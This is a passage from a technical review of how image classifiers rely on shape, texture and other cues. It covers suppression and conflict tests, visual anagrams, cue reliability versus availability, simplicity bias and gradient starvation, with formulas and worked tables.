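Smoothing reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy about as much as the coarse shuffle did, and the fine shuffle reduced it far more. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape, and that the apparent texture preference in the 2019 experiment may have been a reliance on local shape.

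Shuffling cannot separate local shape from the larger elements of a texture. The photographs are 224 pixels wide, so the squares are about 75 pixels across in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. Both shuffles scramble the overall layout, so the fine shuffle's effect isn't purely local. But the coarse shuffle lowers accuracy by only 17%, so most of the fine shuffle's effect must come from breaking up structures that fit inside a 75-pixel square but not a 37-pixel one. In a close-up, these might be an eye and its surroundings, or half a wheel. They might also be parts of a texture, such as a patch of broad stripes.

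Modern training raised ResNet-50's retained accuracy under the fine shuffle from 28% to 62%, with no change in architecture. But a demanding training recipe does not guarantee high retention, since EfficientNet also had one and retained only 24%.

The 0.5 threshold makes the networks look a little more fragile than they are, because a damaged picture can lower a network's confidence without changing its answer. When the researchers took the most probable class instead, the standard ResNet-50's figure rose from 28% to 36%, but the order of the cues stayed the same. The choice of photographs could make the networks look more robust than they are, because pictures that a network classifies with great confidence probably contain plenty of evidence of every kind, so losing any one cue does little harm. On ImageNet's full list of 1,000 classes, average retained accuracy was 62% with texture smoothed,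 compared with 80% in the main experiment, and 24% after the fine shuffle. Finer distinctions between classes could also explain the lower figure for texture. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes, and the exceptions included corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall.

### Medical and satellite images

Suppression needs no hybrid pictures, so it works for subjects where a conflict image would make little sense, such as blood cells. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five collections of everyday photographs, five of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images. Since the collections differ in their number of classes, the team rescaled the results so that 0 means chance and 1 means accuracy on intact images:

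retained accuracy = (accuracy on altered images − chance) / (accuracy on originals − chance)

Networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape. When the researchers suppressed two cues at once, those networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and hardly better than chance with only colour. Satellite networks lost much more accuracy from smoothing, which makes sense for classes like farmland and housing. Medical networks varied more, but most lost a lot of accuracy without colour, except on a set of chest X-rays that was already greyscale.

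Part of the contrast comes from how the networks started. Those for everyday photographs were first trained on ImageNet, while the medical and satellite networks started from random weights. When networks for everyday photographs also started from random weights, they depended more on texture and colour. When the satellite networks were trained on ImageNet first, they lost up to 20% less from smoothing or colour removal. The broad pattern remained after these changes, so general claims about which cues CNNs use may not hold for every type of image. Texture is arguably a legitimate cue for identifying farmland.

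### Is the loss really due to the missing cue?

The transformation in a suppression test doesn't quite remove the target cue or leave everything else unchanged, although the test assumes it does both.

The bilateral filter leaves about half of the measured texture. A network that retains 80% of its accuracy after filtering may be using that remaining texture, so the result probably understates its reliance on texture. Burgert and colleagues accept this but argue that any filter strong enough to remove all the texture would also remove much of the shape. Kim and colleagues similarly object that the method does not fully account for low-level texture. They also object that it depends on a ratio between cues, but this doesn't apply to the retained accuracies above, which are separate figures for each cue.

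Kim and colleagues also ran the suppression test on groups of ResNet-50s trained with different methods. The test did not show the shift towards shape that they expected, even in networks whose training was designed to teach shape. This counts against the test only if the training worked as intended. There is reason to doubt that it did, because Doshi and colleagues found that training on stylised images had little or no effect on a network's ability to recognise whole shapes.

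The unfamiliarity of the altered images is harder to deal with. A network trained on intact photographs might fail on a shuffled picture of a dog even if the squares contained all the evidence it normally uses. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their transformations create artefacts. They found similar patterns when they repeated the experiments on the three kinds of image collection with the second transformation for each cue, but a rotated square is just as unfamiliar as a displaced one. Modern training recipes further complicate comparisons between networks, because many of them cut rectangles out of the training images or paste rectangles into them. Networks trained this way may score better partly because their training images somewhat resembled shuffled pictures.

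The researchers did test one artefact directly. Shuffling creates false edges where unrelated squares meet. They copied the two-pixel-wide borders from each shuffled image onto the intact photograph, which added the grid of false edges and left everything else in place. The retained accuracies were:

| | 4×4, edges only | 4×4, full shuffle | 8×8, edges only | 8×8, full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
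| ResNet-50, standard training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

Full shuffling always did more harm than the false edges alone, which supports the paper's conclusion that the edges do not fully explain the results. But they explain more than the paper's wording suggests. On the finer grid, they account for about half of the standard ResNet-50's loss and about two thirds of the modern one's. They barely affected ConvNeXtV2, so its similar score under full shuffling must have a different cause. These shares are a little too high because the borders also interrupt some real contours. Even so, a good part of the reliance on local shape measured in the main experiment is probably sensitivity to grid lines.

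### Were the two cues suppressed equally?

To conclude that CNNs rely on shape more than texture, one must compare the performance lost when each cue is suppressed. That comparison is fair only if the two transformations were equally severe, but by the researchers' own scores, the fine shuffle removed four fifths of the shape and the bilateral filter removed half of the texture. Jiang and colleagues raised this objection in July 2026 and proposed a common scale for severity.

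They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of its detail at several scales and positions, with no neural network involved. They then find the combinations of measurements that best separate the 16 classes of intact photographs. In that space they compute

J = (spread between the class averages) / (spread within the classes)

for the intact images and again for the altered ones. Their index of damage is 1 − J(altered)/J(intact). It is 0 if the classes are as well separated as before and 0.5 if half of the separation has gone.

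Jiang and colleagues tested five CNNs on images altered at many strengths by either Gaussian blur, which suppresses texture, or grid distortion, which suppresses shape by warping the image smoothly without cutting it up. When the two transformations did equal damage according to the index, all five networks lost more accuracy from blur. Jiang and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the earlier result.

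However, the later study used different transformations as well as a different scale. At one representative pair of settings, before any matching, four of the five CNNs lost more from blur than from distortion. ResNet-50 retained 64% under blur and 72% under distortion, whereas in the earlier study it had retained 28% under the fine shuffle. Replacing the shuffle, which creates false edges, with a distortion that doesn't could therefore account for much of the reversal. Blur is also less selective than the bilateral filter, because it removes about a third of the measured shape along with the texture. Testing the original shuffle and filter on the new scale would show how much of the reversal comes from the matching.

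The scale is also questionable. Two images that have lost the same amount of information according to a set of hand-designed measurements may have lost very different amounts for a neural network. Jiang and colleagues also fitted their space, using up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 photographs that provide the baseline, which probably exaggerates how well separated the intact classes were. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends. They acknowledge that their conclusions depend on the transformations and measurements they chose. Their criticism of the earlier comparison holds even if their own ranking is wrong, but neither ranking of shape and texture is currently secure.

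### Testing for whole shapes

A classifier that loses little accuracy under the coarse shuffle may be unable to use an object's layout, or it may be able to use layout but not need it. People can clearly use layout, yet they retained 97%, so the shuffle alone can't settle the question for a network. Settling it requires pictures that the network can classify only by layout, and Doshi and colleagues built their visual anagrams to provide them.

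The benchmark has 72 pairs of pictures, covering nine kinds of animal. Both pictures in a pair are made of the same 16 tiles, arranged differently. At each step, the image generator adjusted the tiles so that one arrangement looked more like a wolf, for example, and the other more like an elephant. The standard ResNet-50 solved 12 of the 72 pairs, which is far above chance but well below the best transformers.

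Rearranging tiles also creates new local patterns at their borders, and a model might use these to classify the image without using its overall arrangement. To rule this out, Doshi and colleagues tested BagNets, which process only small regions of an image. The three versions scored between 41% and 61% on ImageNet, so small regions hold a lot of usable information about ordinary photographs. On the anagrams, they solved between one and four pairs.

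The researchers also examined how a high-scoring transformer, DINOv2, solves the task. Its performance collapsed when patches in the middle layers could receive information only from neighbours one or two steps away, but changed little when the researchers blocked those neighbours and left distant patches connected. They also compared networks' internal responses to pairs of pictures. Near the output of a large caption-trained transformer, two wolves made of different tiles produced more similar responses than a wolf and an elephant made of the same tiles. In ResNet-50, shared tiles mattered more than a shared animal all the way to the final layer.

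The anagrams are also unfamiliar pictures, painted in black on grey, and some networks may do badly for that reason. But the scores correlate with behaviour on more ordinary images. Across the 86 models, the correlation between anagram score and relying on the object instead of its background was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. The anagram score is therefore a much better predictor of background reliance, one of the most common shortcuts.

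This result and the shuffling results give a fairly consistent picture of the standard ResNet-50, which needs pieces of objects larger than 37 pixels but makes limited use of how they fit together. It therefore relies on shape only in a weak sense, but people will probably take "shape" to mean the outline of a whole object, such as a cat.

### Reading the two tests together

Conflict and suppression results can occur in any combination. For shape and texture, they permit the following conclusions:

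| When cues conflict | When texture is removed | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Texture wins | Accuracy falls a lot | Texture outweighs shape, and the other cues are often too weak alone. Expect errors when texture misleads and when it is missing. |
| Texture wins | Accuracy falls a little | Other cues are sufficient, but texture overrides them. Expect errors mainly when texture misleads. |
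| Shape wins | Accuracy falls a lot | The classifier uses both cues. It may need texture to separate classes of similar shape, or the smoothing may have damaged the shape too. |
| Shape wins | Accuracy falls a little | Texture has little influence on these images. The classifier may still be using fragments instead of whole shapes. |

These interpretations assume that the conflict images show both cues clearly and that the suppression removes the texture. If half the texture is still there, a small drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on it. A large drop is also weak evidence of reliance on texture if the suppression has made the images strange in other ways.

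In the second row's case, a developer who checked for shortcuts with only the suppression test would see a small loss and might wrongly decide that texture was not a problem. The ResNet-50 with modern training belongs in this row. The standard ResNet-50 lies somewhere between the first two rows, since it lost 20% of its accuracy with the bilateral filter and 36% with blur.

The dispute over whether CNNs are texture-biased is partly about the word "bias", which can mean either preference or reliance. Geirhos and colleagues measured preference in 2019, so a suppression test, which measures reliance, cannot refute their result, although the title of the paper by Burgert and colleagues suggests it can. Changing the conflict images gives better evidence against a general texture preference. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's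 shape bias rose from 21% to 66% when a mask removed the texture outside the object. The rise did not come from guessing, because the network's answers matched one of the two cues about as often as before. Shrinking the masked object to half its size raised shape bias to 88%. The texture preference measured in 2019 was real, but it depended heavily on texture covering the whole image.

Some researchers go further and blame convolution itself. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that small filters favour local patterns, and that more data will not change this. He trained small networks to tell striped squares from dotted circles, so either shape or texture was enough to give the answer, and then ran both kinds of test on the same simple images. The networks followed texture when the cues conflicted, and did better with texture alone than with shape alone. This is good evidence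 that the two tests can agree when the stimuli are clean, but poor evidence that convolution is to blame, because a vision transformer and a plain network with no built-in local filters also did better with texture alone. For the texture-only test, Kayyam also filled the whole image with the pattern, so the networks saw more of it than they had in training.

Results on ImageNet also suggest that convolution is not the sole cause. *Do ImageNet-Trained Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Wang et al., 2025) found that both CNNs and transformers learn shortcuts that mostly follow texture patterns. These shortcuts help on new test sets that keep the texture but hurt performance on renditions of the objects that lack it. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the anagram study, reports that transformers trained on labels fail at anagrams much as CNNs do. Transformers trained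 on captions do well, so the kind of training makes the difference for this architecture. It is less clear whether caption training would also help CNNs, because all the caption-trained models listed in the anagram study are transformers.

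## Reliability and availability: why some cues are learned in preference to others

Which cues a network learns to use depends largely on their reliability and availability. *Cue reliability* is how well a cue predicts the label in a given set of images. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input, regardless of how well the cue predicts the label. In many experiments networks follow the less reliable of two cues, so reliability alone cannot explain which cues they learn. If it did, a network would favour a shortcut over the intended feature only when the shortcut predicted the label better.

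### Measuring reliability

The simplest measure of reliability is the match probability p, the share of images in which the cue indicates the correct class. Park and colleagues, who vary p in their training experiments, also express reliability as mutual information, the amount by which seeing the cue reduces uncertainty about the label. Mutual information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

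With K equally common classes, the uncertainty is log2 K bits before anyone sees the cue. Afterwards, the class that the cue indicates has probability p. If mismatches fall evenly on the other classes, each of those has probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). Subtracting the uncertainty that remains gives

I = log2 K + p log2 p + (1 − p) log2((1 − p)/(K − 1))

For ten classes, the formula gives these values:

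| Match probability p | Information about the label (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.10 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 1.72 |
| 0.95 | 2.88 |
| 1.00 | 3.32 |

A texture that matches the label half the time carries 22% as much information about the label as one that always matches, and raising the match probability p from 0.75 to 1 nearly doubles the information. A texture that never matches still carries 0.15 bits because it rules out one class, so a researcher who wants to make texture uninformative has to set p to chance rather than zero.

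Both measures describe the images, not the network. A mark one pixel wide and a background that fills the picture have the same mutual information with the label if they match it equally often, but one may be much easier for a network to use.

### Varying availability separately

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated artificial data in which they could set reliability and availability independently. Each example starts as two numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the shortcut cue. A program draws each number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +μ for one class and −μ for the other. A larger μ reduces the overlap between the classes and makes the cue more reliable. A μ of 1 gives a reliability of 0.84, and a μ of 1.5 gives 0.93. The program then mixes the two numbers into a list of 100 values, which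 is the network's only input.

The researchers changed availability in two ways. *Amplification* multiplies a cue before it enters the list, much like raising a cue's contrast in a photograph or making it cover more pixels. This scales the whole bell curve, including the overlap, so the cue becomes no more reliable. *Nesting* passes the cue through the layers of a random network, so recovering it takes more computation.

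Even a statistically optimal classifier would use the shortcut cue somewhat, so Hermann and colleagues compared each network with one. They gave both 900 test points covering all combinations of the two numbers. A classifier's reliance score is how closely its answers follow the shortcut cue minus how closely they follow the intended feature. The *shortcut bias* is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's, on a scale from −1 to 1. A network with a bias of zero uses the shortcut exactly as much as the data justify.

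The intended feature had a reliability of 0.9 throughout. When the shortcut cue was equally reliable but more amplified, networks were biased toward it. With enough amplification, they were biased toward it even when it was less reliable. For example, the bias was clear when the shortcut cue had a reliability of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the intended feature. Adding layers increased this bias.

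Nonlinearity also increased the bias. Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Without such a function, a network of any depth can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. Linear networks showed little shortcut bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce it. Networks also preferred easily recovered cues to deeply nested ones.

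### Object size and backgrounds

An amplification ratio of 64 is extreme, but much smaller differences had an effect in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small standard CNN, on pictures containing a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape as a cue. The circle's colour was the shortcut, and the circle's area was one to five times that of the square. When the two colours were equally reliable, the shortcut bias grew with the size of the circle. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even when that was the less reliable cue.

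This may help explain why backgrounds and surface textures so often become shortcuts, since both tend to cover many pixels. It also fits the earlier finding that ResNet-50's shape bias rose sharply when a mask removed the texture around the object. However, that experiment changed only the test images, so it shows how much a cue's area affects a trained network but leaves open which cue the network would have learned from masked images.

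The researchers then used Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They kept the bird's reliability as a cue at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more reliable, ResNet-18's accuracy on images where the bird and background conflicted fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on these images. The same changes affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, although pretraining reduced its reliance on the background.

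### Strength against separation

Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for how availability and reliability trade off in a network with one hidden layer. They used the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so they could calculate what the network would learn. They then examined how sensitive the resulting predictions are to rescaling each cue.

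In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. In a ReLU network, the sign of

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

determines which is greater, where a is a cue's strength (its amplification) and μ its separation. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of strength and separation.

Suppose the shortcut cue has strength 2 and separation 1, and the intended feature has strength 1 and separation 1.5. Their reliabilities are 0.84 and 0.93, so the shortcut cue is wrong more than twice as often. The classifier still learns the shortcut cue in preference to the intended feature, because the product of strength and separation is 2 for the shortcut cue and 1.5 for the intended feature. This reverses if the shortcut cue's strength falls below 1.5. At 1.2, for example, the classifier learns the intended feature in preference, even though the shortcut cue is still stronger.

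The derivation approximates the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic curve, and assumes that the network is very wide and that the examples of each class lie very close to their centre. With so little spread, both cues would be right almost every time, so the example above, with reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.93, falls outside the range for which the formula was derived. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size in a real network, because the difference between the cues appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

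The linear result is weaker than it looks because, under these approximations, rescaling a cue changes only the overall size of a linear network's output, which the measure ignores. The experiments are better evidence that linear networks have little bias.

### Choosing between perfect cues

Some older experiments removed differences in reliability by making every cue perfectly predictive. The best known is a task that Shah and colleagues introduced in 2020 to study *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to arrive at simple rules. Each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck. Either half is enough to solve the task, but the trained networks used only the digit. Larger networks, adversarial training and combining several networks did not change this.

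*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports the same result in a rerun. Accuracy was about 48%, roughly chance, when the digit half was randomised, and about 99.9% when the photograph half was. Adding a penalty meant to favour simple functions made no difference, which is unsurprising because the failure comes from learning the simple rule.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, examined what such a network had learned, using a mathematical decomposition that splits a layer's weights into input patterns and ranks them by how strongly the layer responds to each. In the first layer of a small network, the top two patterns were digit detectors, with little signal in the photograph half. Yunis then trained a new network that could not use the top three patterns in each layer, and repeated this over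 many rounds, blocking more patterns each time.

Yunis tested the networks by replacing either the digit half or the vehicle half of each image with one from the other class, leaving the label unchanged. In early rounds, swapping the digits caused errors on nearly every image, while swapping the vehicles had almost no effect. In late rounds, swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 60% of images. The network could therefore use the vehicles once the digit patterns were blocked, although its ordinary accuracy fell as it came to depend on the harder cue. In ordinary training, the digits soon brought the loss close to zero, which left almost no gradient for learning other cues. This effect is known as gradient starvation.

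Yunis also tested whether the middle layers contained information about the vehicles by training a *probe*, a simple classifier, on their outputs while holding the network's weights fixed. The probe identified the vehicle with 65.1% accuracy in networks from early rounds and 69.3% in networks from late rounds. This improvement of 4.2 points is slight, given that the second figure has an uncertainty of 3.9 points. On a larger network trained on ImageNet, the blocking method did barely better than ordinary retraining.

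Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran a similar experiment with more cues. They trained networks on simple drawn shapes whose colour, size, shape and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on images in which the cues disagreed. A plain network, a CNN and a vision transformer all followed colour almost every time. When colour was not available as a cue, they followed size. Their preferences were less consistent on photographs of faces, where they most often followed ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these three cues fully explained the networks' accuracy, so the photographs probably contained another, unlabelled cue.

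Networks preferred cues in much the same order across architectures and ten random starts. Scimeca and colleagues attribute this order to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could compute a rule. Many more settings of a network's weights correspond to simple rules than to complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly in general, but the preferences correlated well with estimates of it.

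These experiments show that availability can determine which of several equally reliable cues a network learns. Because no cue was more reliable than another, they don't test whether availability can outweigh reliability. One cue was also enough to classify all the training data, whereas a real shortcut usually has at least a few exceptions.

### How the amount of data changes the choice

If the simple cue has exceptions, more training images can make the complicated cue worth learning. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as data compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N images they already have. One can send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by the corrections the rule needs. The total cost is

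cost of the rule + N × average cost of corrections per image

The first term is fixed and the second grows with the number of images. With few images, a simple rule gives the smaller total even if it needs many corrections, but with enough images, a more complex and accurate rule does.

Suppose two classes are equally common, an intended feature always gives the right label, and its rule takes 4,500 more bits to encode than a colour rule. If colour is right 95% of the time, correcting its errors takes 0.29 bits per image, so the intended feature needs fewer bits in total after about 15,700 images. If colour is right 99% of the time, that happens after about 55,700 images. If colour is always right, it never happens. This would explain why the networks in Shah and colleagues' task never switched to using the vehicles.

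To test the account, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell small digits from large ones in images with three cues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a pattern of dots along one edge. For each cue, they trained networks on increasing amounts of data in which only that cue was informative. They estimated the complexity of each rule from how much extra error the networks made before learning it, so a simple rule in this sense is one that a network can learn from few examples.

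They then trained new networks on images containing competing cues and recorded how much data the networks needed to switch from one cue to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. With little data, networks used colour, and with more they used the shape of the digit. When colour was less reliable, they switched to shape with less data.

More training data could also make networks less accurate on new groups of images. In another version of the task, the dot patterns revealed which group an image came from, which made them the best predictor in training but a poor one for new groups. Learning them meant memorising many patterns, so networks used the digit's shape until they had enough data to make the patterns worthwhile. When there were more patterns to memorise, networks needed more data before they switched.

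Collecting more images of the same kind therefore helps when the shortcut is simple and the intended feature is the better predictor, but it may do harm when the shortcut is complicated and predicts better. The theory assumes that a network uses one cue at a time, although the networks in the experiments blended cues near the switching points. Natural photographs, in which many partly reliable cues overlap, would be a harder test.

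### Which patterns training learns fastest

The kernel that Hermann and colleagues used can also help explain more directly which cues a network learns. It can be split into output patterns called *eigenfunctions*, each with an *eigenvalue* that determines how fast the network learns the pattern. The remaining error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is training time and η is the learning rate. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue that shortcuts correspond to the patterns with the largest eigenvalues.

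The analysis begins with a linear network and data that fall into clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. In most training images, the shortcut cue agrees with the label, and these images form the majority clusters. Patterns associated with large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. These patterns can also have more influence on the trained network.

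A simplified case of their formula shows when this happens. Suppose the clusters lie one unit from the origin, in perpendicular directions. A cluster with a share π of the data then gets a final weight proportional to π/(s + π), where s is the average variance within clusters. For clusters with 45% and 5% of the data, this fraction is 0.31 and 0.05 if s is 1, but 0.98 and 0.83 if s is 0.01. The large cluster dominates the finished network only when the images within each cluster vary a lot. Lim and colleagues point out that images in real collections do vary this way, and that the small spread Hermann and colleagues assumed would hide the effect.

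Hermann and colleagues find little shortcut bias in linear networks, while Lim and colleagues use such networks to explain shortcuts. These results are compatible because the two studies measure different things. Lim and colleagues' weights minimise the squared error on the training distribution, so a heavy weight on the majority pattern can be optimal for that distribution. Hermann and colleagues would count only reliance beyond that optimum as bias.

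Lim and colleagues extended the account to nonlinear networks by measuring availability, which they define as how well a set of labels aligns with the top eigenfunctions. On digits with a patch in the corner, availability rose as the patch grew from one to seven pixels across, which agrees with the results on object size. In Waterbirds and a collection of celebrity faces, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true ones. But the differences were small, and in one Waterbirds comparison the reported uncertainty was about three times the difference.

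### Differences between architectures

Architecture can change how strongly a network favours an available cue, although the architectures in Scimeca and colleagues' study agreed with one another. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026) compares three kinds of network on images with added artificial cues. CNNs trained with small steps were less likely to rely entirely on the added cues. Vision transformers made almost no use of the images' real content, especially when the researchers removed the information about where each patch belonged.

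Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, varied the reliability and availability of cues independently in transformers and multilayer perceptrons, a plainer type of network. The inputs were strings of symbols instead of images. Each cue was a parity rule, in which the answer depends on whether the number of ones at half of the string's positions is odd. The network isn't told which half, so the rule is harder to find, and therefore less available, in longer strings. There are 6 possible halves with 4 positions and 184,756 with 20. Flipping some of the answers at random lowers the cue's reliability without changing the length of the string.

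Transformers handled unreliable cues better but had difficulty learning complicated ones, even when they were highly reliable. The plain networks showed the opposite pattern and improved steadily with more data. When transformers were trained for a fixed number of steps, more distinct examples could lower their final accuracy because they learned more slowly. The compression account leaves out this practical limit because it includes the amount of data but not the training time.

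The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers also had about 35 times as many weights, a different learning rate and extra measures against overfitting. Parity rules are also unlike most visual cues, because no single position gives any information about the answer. The safest conclusion is that availability depends on the cue and the network together.

### When texture is the intended feature

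Accounts of shortcut learning usually treat texture as the easy cue and shape as the intended one. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks in which fine texture is the right evidence, including classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They split each image into wave patterns ranging from low frequencies (coarse shading) to high frequencies (fine detail). Networks trained on these tasks based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies.

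When the researchers removed those frequencies from both the training and test images, matched accuracy rose by up to 10%. A statistically optimal classifier would not gain from losing part of its input, because it could already ignore that part. The gain is therefore strong evidence that training had favoured an easy cue over a more useful one. ResNet-50, a smaller CNN and two vision transformers all gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects, accuracy rose by only 0.6%.

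Accuracy on altered images rose by up to 40%, but that figure comes from images with artificial fog. This fog mainly affects low frequencies, so removing those frequencies also removed much of the fog. Photographs taken against unfamiliar backgrounds are a fairer test, and accuracy on them rose by at most 8%.

The results are also evidence against the idea that texture is inherently easy to learn. The reliance on shading in fabrics and the preference for fine texture over coarse shape in the 2019 conflict test may both depend on how much of the image a cue covers. Some researchers propose instead that networks learn low-frequency cues first because those cues are simpler. That would explain the reliance on shading, but it fits poorly with the preference for fine texture.

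### Is the explanation circular?

It is circular to say that a network used the background because the background was more available if the only evidence of availability is that the network used it. Part of Hermann and colleagues' Waterbirds study is open to this objection. They found that the network relied on the background more than its reliability justified and concluded that the background must have been more available. Their definition allows this circular reasoning because it describes availability as whatever makes a model use a cue more than statistics would predict.

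Their other experiments are not circular. In the generated data and the pictures of circles and squares, they set amplification or size before training and then observed what the network learned. In Waterbirds, they predicted that shrinking or blanking the background would reduce reliance on it, and it did. Marty and colleagues also avoid circularity, because they estimate how hard each cue is to learn by training separate networks with no competing cue. They then use these estimates to predict which cue a network will learn when the cues compete.

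Measuring availability in the untrained network is better still, because it then gives a testable prediction of which cue the network will prefer. A 2020 study that Hermann and colleagues cite did this with pairs of equally reliable cues. Networks usually came to prefer the cue that a linear probe could identify best before training.

Researchers have not agreed on a general measure of how simple a cue is. Paren lists proposals to define a simple cue by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes, by its frequency, by how few weights a network needs to learn it, or by how well a probe can identify it before training. Paren expects most of these to agree outside specially constructed cases. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that several earlier measures depended on controlled datasets and on how well the models performed, and proposes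 one that uses frequency instead.

Lim and colleagues' evidence from real photographs is more circular than their theory, because they chose the shortcut labels by looking at what trained networks predicted for each group of test images. In Waterbirds, this produced a label that was positive only for waterbirds on water, which combines both cues. The fact that this label aligns well with the kernel shows that the measure is consistent with what the network learned, but not that anyone could have predicted it.

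The availability measure also failed in one test. Lim and colleagues made the birds 40% smaller and trained a network from random weights. The background had lower availability than the true label throughout, yet the network's final predictions followed the background more closely than the label. Most of the training images showed landbirds, and the network at first classified every image as a landbird, which distorted the comparison.

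Earlier training can reverse which of two labels is more available to a network. Lim and colleagues trained networks to separate cats from dogs when most of the cats were dark and most of the dogs were light. When a network started from random weights, the label that depended on colour was more available, and the network relied on it. When it started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, the true label was more available, and the network relied more on that label. A measurement of availability therefore applies to a particular starting network.

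Even a measurement taken before training may not separate availability from reliability. Lim and colleagues found that a shortcut's measured availability rose when they correlated it more strongly with the true label. One likely reason is that images sharing a reliable cue also share the intended feature. If nearly every digit with a corner patch is a low number, those images have similar digit shapes as well as the same patch, and the kernel reflects both similarities. Measuring the availability of the patch alone would require images in which it appears equally often with every digit.

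## How a cue learned first holds back the intended feature

When a network learns an easy cue first, the loss can fall close to zero, leaving little gradient for learning other features. This effect, called gradient starvation, can cause a lasting reliance on the cue. In some settings, however, it only delays learning of the intended feature. The length of the delay depends on how many training examples the shortcut fails on and whether the network can memorise them.

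### How the gradient shrinks

The usual training loss, −log p, is known as cross-entropy. With two classes, a network gives each image a single score, and the image's *margin* is that score counted in favour of the correct class. A margin of m corresponds to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) for the correct label. When the margin rises slightly, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − p. Every weight's gradient for that image contains this factor, so an image that the network already classifies confidently barely changes any weight:

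| Probability of the correct label | Margin | Loss | Gradient factor, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The push towards using the intended feature weakens as the network becomes confident, whichever cue produced the confidence. Suppose 1,000 training images all show the intended feature equally clearly, and a network has so far learned only a shortcut. The push is proportional to the sum of 1 − p over all the images, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Before training, every p is about 0.5, so the sum is about 500. If the shortcut is always right and the network has become 99.9% confident, the sum is 1. The push has fallen to about a five-hundredth of its original size, even though the intended feature is as informative as before.

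Exceptions to the shortcut keep some of the push alive. Suppose the shortcut matches the label in 95% of the images. A network with nothing else to go on gets its lowest loss by being 95% confident in the shortcut. Each of the 950 majority images then contributes 0.05 to the sum and each of the 50 minority images contributes 0.95, which makes 47.5 from each group. The two groups push the shortcut's weight in opposite directions and cancel out, so it stops growing. But both groups push towards the intended feature, and their contributions add up to 95. For other reliabilities the sum is:

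| Cue reliability | Push before training | Push once the network has fitted the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 180 |
| 95% | 500 | 95 |
| 99% | 500 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 2 |

Half of the remaining push always comes from the minority images, even when there is only one of them in a thousand.

### The first accounts of starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term. They analysed a small network and a class in which every image contains one feature and only a fraction λ of the images also contains a second. Neither feature ever appears in the other class, so each is conclusive evidence when present. Training stops when the network reaches a chosen confidence, 1 − δ, on every image in the class. They proved that its confidence on an image with only the rarer feature is then at most

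1 / (1 + e^(−λ log((1 − δ)/δ)))

If one image in ten has the rarer feature and training stops at 99% confidence, the bound is 61%, not far above chance. Continuing to 99.99% confidence raises the bound only to 72%. For the bound to reach 90%, the network would have to train until it gave the wrong class a probability below three in ten billion. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that images of different classes activate different units from the start.

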